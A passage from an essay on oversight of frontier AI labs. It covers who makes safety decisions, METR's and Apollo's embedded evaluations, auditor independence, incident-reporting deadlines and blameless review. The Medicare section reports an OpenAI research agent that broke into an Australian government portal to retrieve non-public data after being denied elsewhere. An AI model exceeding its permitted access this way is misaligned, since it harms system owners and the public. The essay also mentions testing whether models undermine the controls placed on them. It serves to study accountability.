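| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Councils inside Google DeepMind and Google, which approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | The councils, by withholding approval | The framework describes no report to the board of Alphabet, the parent company |

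All three companies leave the decision to management. OpenAI's framework separates advisers from decision-makers most clearly and expressly lets directors overrule management. Anthropic's assigns the decision to two named posts, so an investigator would know whom to question. Google DeepMind's refers to councils, so an investigator would first have to find out who sat on them and how they voted. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least quarterly.

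Anthropic's officer shows how hard it is to apply the three lines to such a company. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. The banking commission would have disliked this, because he helped to lead the research whose risks he had to judge. But the commission also complained that risk officers lacked the standing to challenge anyone, and a co-founder has that standing. A company may have to choose between an influential overseer and an independent one, at least until it has directors or auditors who can provide the independence.

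These decisions can be close calls, so it matters who makes them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026. The company meets it when it observes or expects capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

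### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic by the time of that filing. Its findings are directly relevant to the threshold.

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

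A difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. METR's central estimate was about two, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. So the August wording was defensible as arithmetic. But it understated how close the company might be to a threshold with consequences, and the company bound by that threshold chose the wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

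An internal risk team could have made the same objection in August, and perhaps somebody did, but the public would not have heard about it. METR could both read the private version and publish its disagreement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An outside reader therefore learns METR's verdict and roughly what is missing, but has to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

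These were better terms than METR had worked under until then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can influence how reviewers word their findings even if the company has never used it.

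### Who chooses the auditors, and who pays them

Anthropic chose METR. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the qualities it looks for in an evaluator. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test fairly well. It took no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

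Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, meets those criteria less well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and would prefer money from a shared pool or from government, but neither source exists yet. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make a check worthless, but those auditors work to standards written by others and can lose their licence for ignoring them. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

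OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Access varies with the task, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which the assessors may receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk to the staff responsible.

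One of the four, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

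The rule on employees seems the most restrictive of these, because auditors usually learn from conversations that a written procedure isn't followed. If such a rule had applied to an inquiry at Uber, investigators would have needed Uber's confirmation or separate proof to report an operator's remark that nobody watched the camera recordings. The right to disclose a refusal reduces the harm, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

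Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders' access. An evaluator with the same access as an employee is one more target through which someone could steal a model's secrets. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Other developers are due to hire auditors too. On 3 December 2026, the White House published dates for commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments and their dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those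 controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

On paper, this is close to the three lines model, with an outside firm doing much of what internal auditors would do. But each company hires its own auditor, the commitments are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, the auditors also arrive a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. An auditor might use that month to help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work.

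### Twelve weeks to report a breach

Auditors check a company periodically. Between audits, outsiders rely on the company to report problems, and in 2026 the Australian government found that such reports can be slow to arrive.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was using internally was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

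| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
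| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office knows | 92 |

The delay had three parts. For 54 days, records of the breach existed but nobody acted on them, which is an inspection failure of the kind Baum and colleagues describe. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back over billions of agent runs, then waited another 29 days before reporting it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government took the last nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

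A duty to report needs a deadline, because even a conscientious investigator would want to wait for a complete account. Without a deadline, there was a respectable reason to wait another day on each of those 29 days. The duty should also belong to one named person, because others in the company can delay a report without ever deciding not to send it. A security team wants to be sure of its facts, lawyers want to limit what the company admits, and executives may want to choose the moment. If the named person has to send the report by Friday, the others have until then to give her their comments.

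The law now sets deadlines for some incidents involving AI.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice with the postponed high-risk rules, so from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
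| EU code of practice, for developers of the most capable general-purpose models that have signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Now |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
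| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | From 1 January 2027 |

OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines if they had applied to the Medicare breach and started on 12 August. New York's would have expired on 15 August and the longest on 27 August, two weeks before the email. Article 73 also addresses OpenAI's reason for waiting, because it lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

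But these laws probably would not have required a report to the Australian government, because they direct reports to authorities in Europe, California or New York. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and an agent that reads files on a statistics server falls well short of that. Australia had no comparable law, though its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

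The deadlines also start only when a company becomes aware of an incident or establishes that one has occurred, so they don't cover the first 54 days. A company that seldom reads its logs gets more time than one that reads them daily. Regulators could correct this by setting a maximum interval between inspections, or by asking in every case when the company could first have known.

These duties fall on companies, which can leave it unclear who inside the company must act. The payment firm could settle this by adding a row to its chart for reporting fraud to the bank. A named risk manager would be accountable, with a deputy to cover her holidays. She would have 24 hours from when anyone at the firm first suspected fraud, and could send the report without the finance director's approval. The row should also name who receives the report, because an email sent to a general inbox on a Friday evening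 would meet the deadline but might not reach anyone until Monday.

### Whether to punish the people who report

The risk manager can report only what colleagues tell her, and they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for speaking up. Many software companies therefore hold blameless reviews after an incident. Participants assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for what in the system let the mistake through. This assumption is usually useful for built-in oversight, because the cause is often a threshold, a default or a missing handover.

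The best evidence that people disclose more when they are protected comes from other fields. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their own errors confidentially and without punishment. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation working group, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Errors themselves had not increased sixtyfold, so controllers must previously have left many unreported. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their members felt safer admitting them. Organizations have to know about faults to fix them, though neither result proves that more reports lead to fewer accidents.

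Blameless review weakens accountability because Bovens's forum has to be able to impose some consequence. A victim may reasonably feel that a review in which nobody can be at fault excuses everyone. The assumption of good faith is also sometimes false. Officials in the Robodebt scheme misled the Ombudsman about their legal advice, and a review that began by assuming their good intentions would have been even easier to mislead.

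Protection can also make later punishment harder. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions by the two corrupt Robodebt officials, for example, but the anti-corruption commission might not have obtained those admissions without that protection. After the Uber crash, the NTSB investigated the causes and prosecutors handled the charges, which avoided some of this conflict. This separation put Uber's staffing and braking decisions on the public record, though it did not divide the blame fairly.

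The Danish law may be a workable compromise. It protected air traffic controllers who reported within 72 hours, except in cases of sabotage or negligence due to drink or drugs, and made it an offence not to report. The threat of punishment therefore encouraged disclosure. AI companies could similarly protect staff who promptly report a mistake and discipline those who hide one or fail to act on somebody else's report.

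This compromise fits operators and designers better than executives. When an operator releases a bad payment by mistake, the firm learns more from hearing about it than from punishing the operator. An executive who reduces the crew of a test car, or launches a system after learning that nobody has tested its second check, has had time to consider the decision, and reporting it promptly afterwards shouldn't excuse it. If blameless review covers such decisions too, it protects the people who have the most power over the system and the most say in how the review is run.
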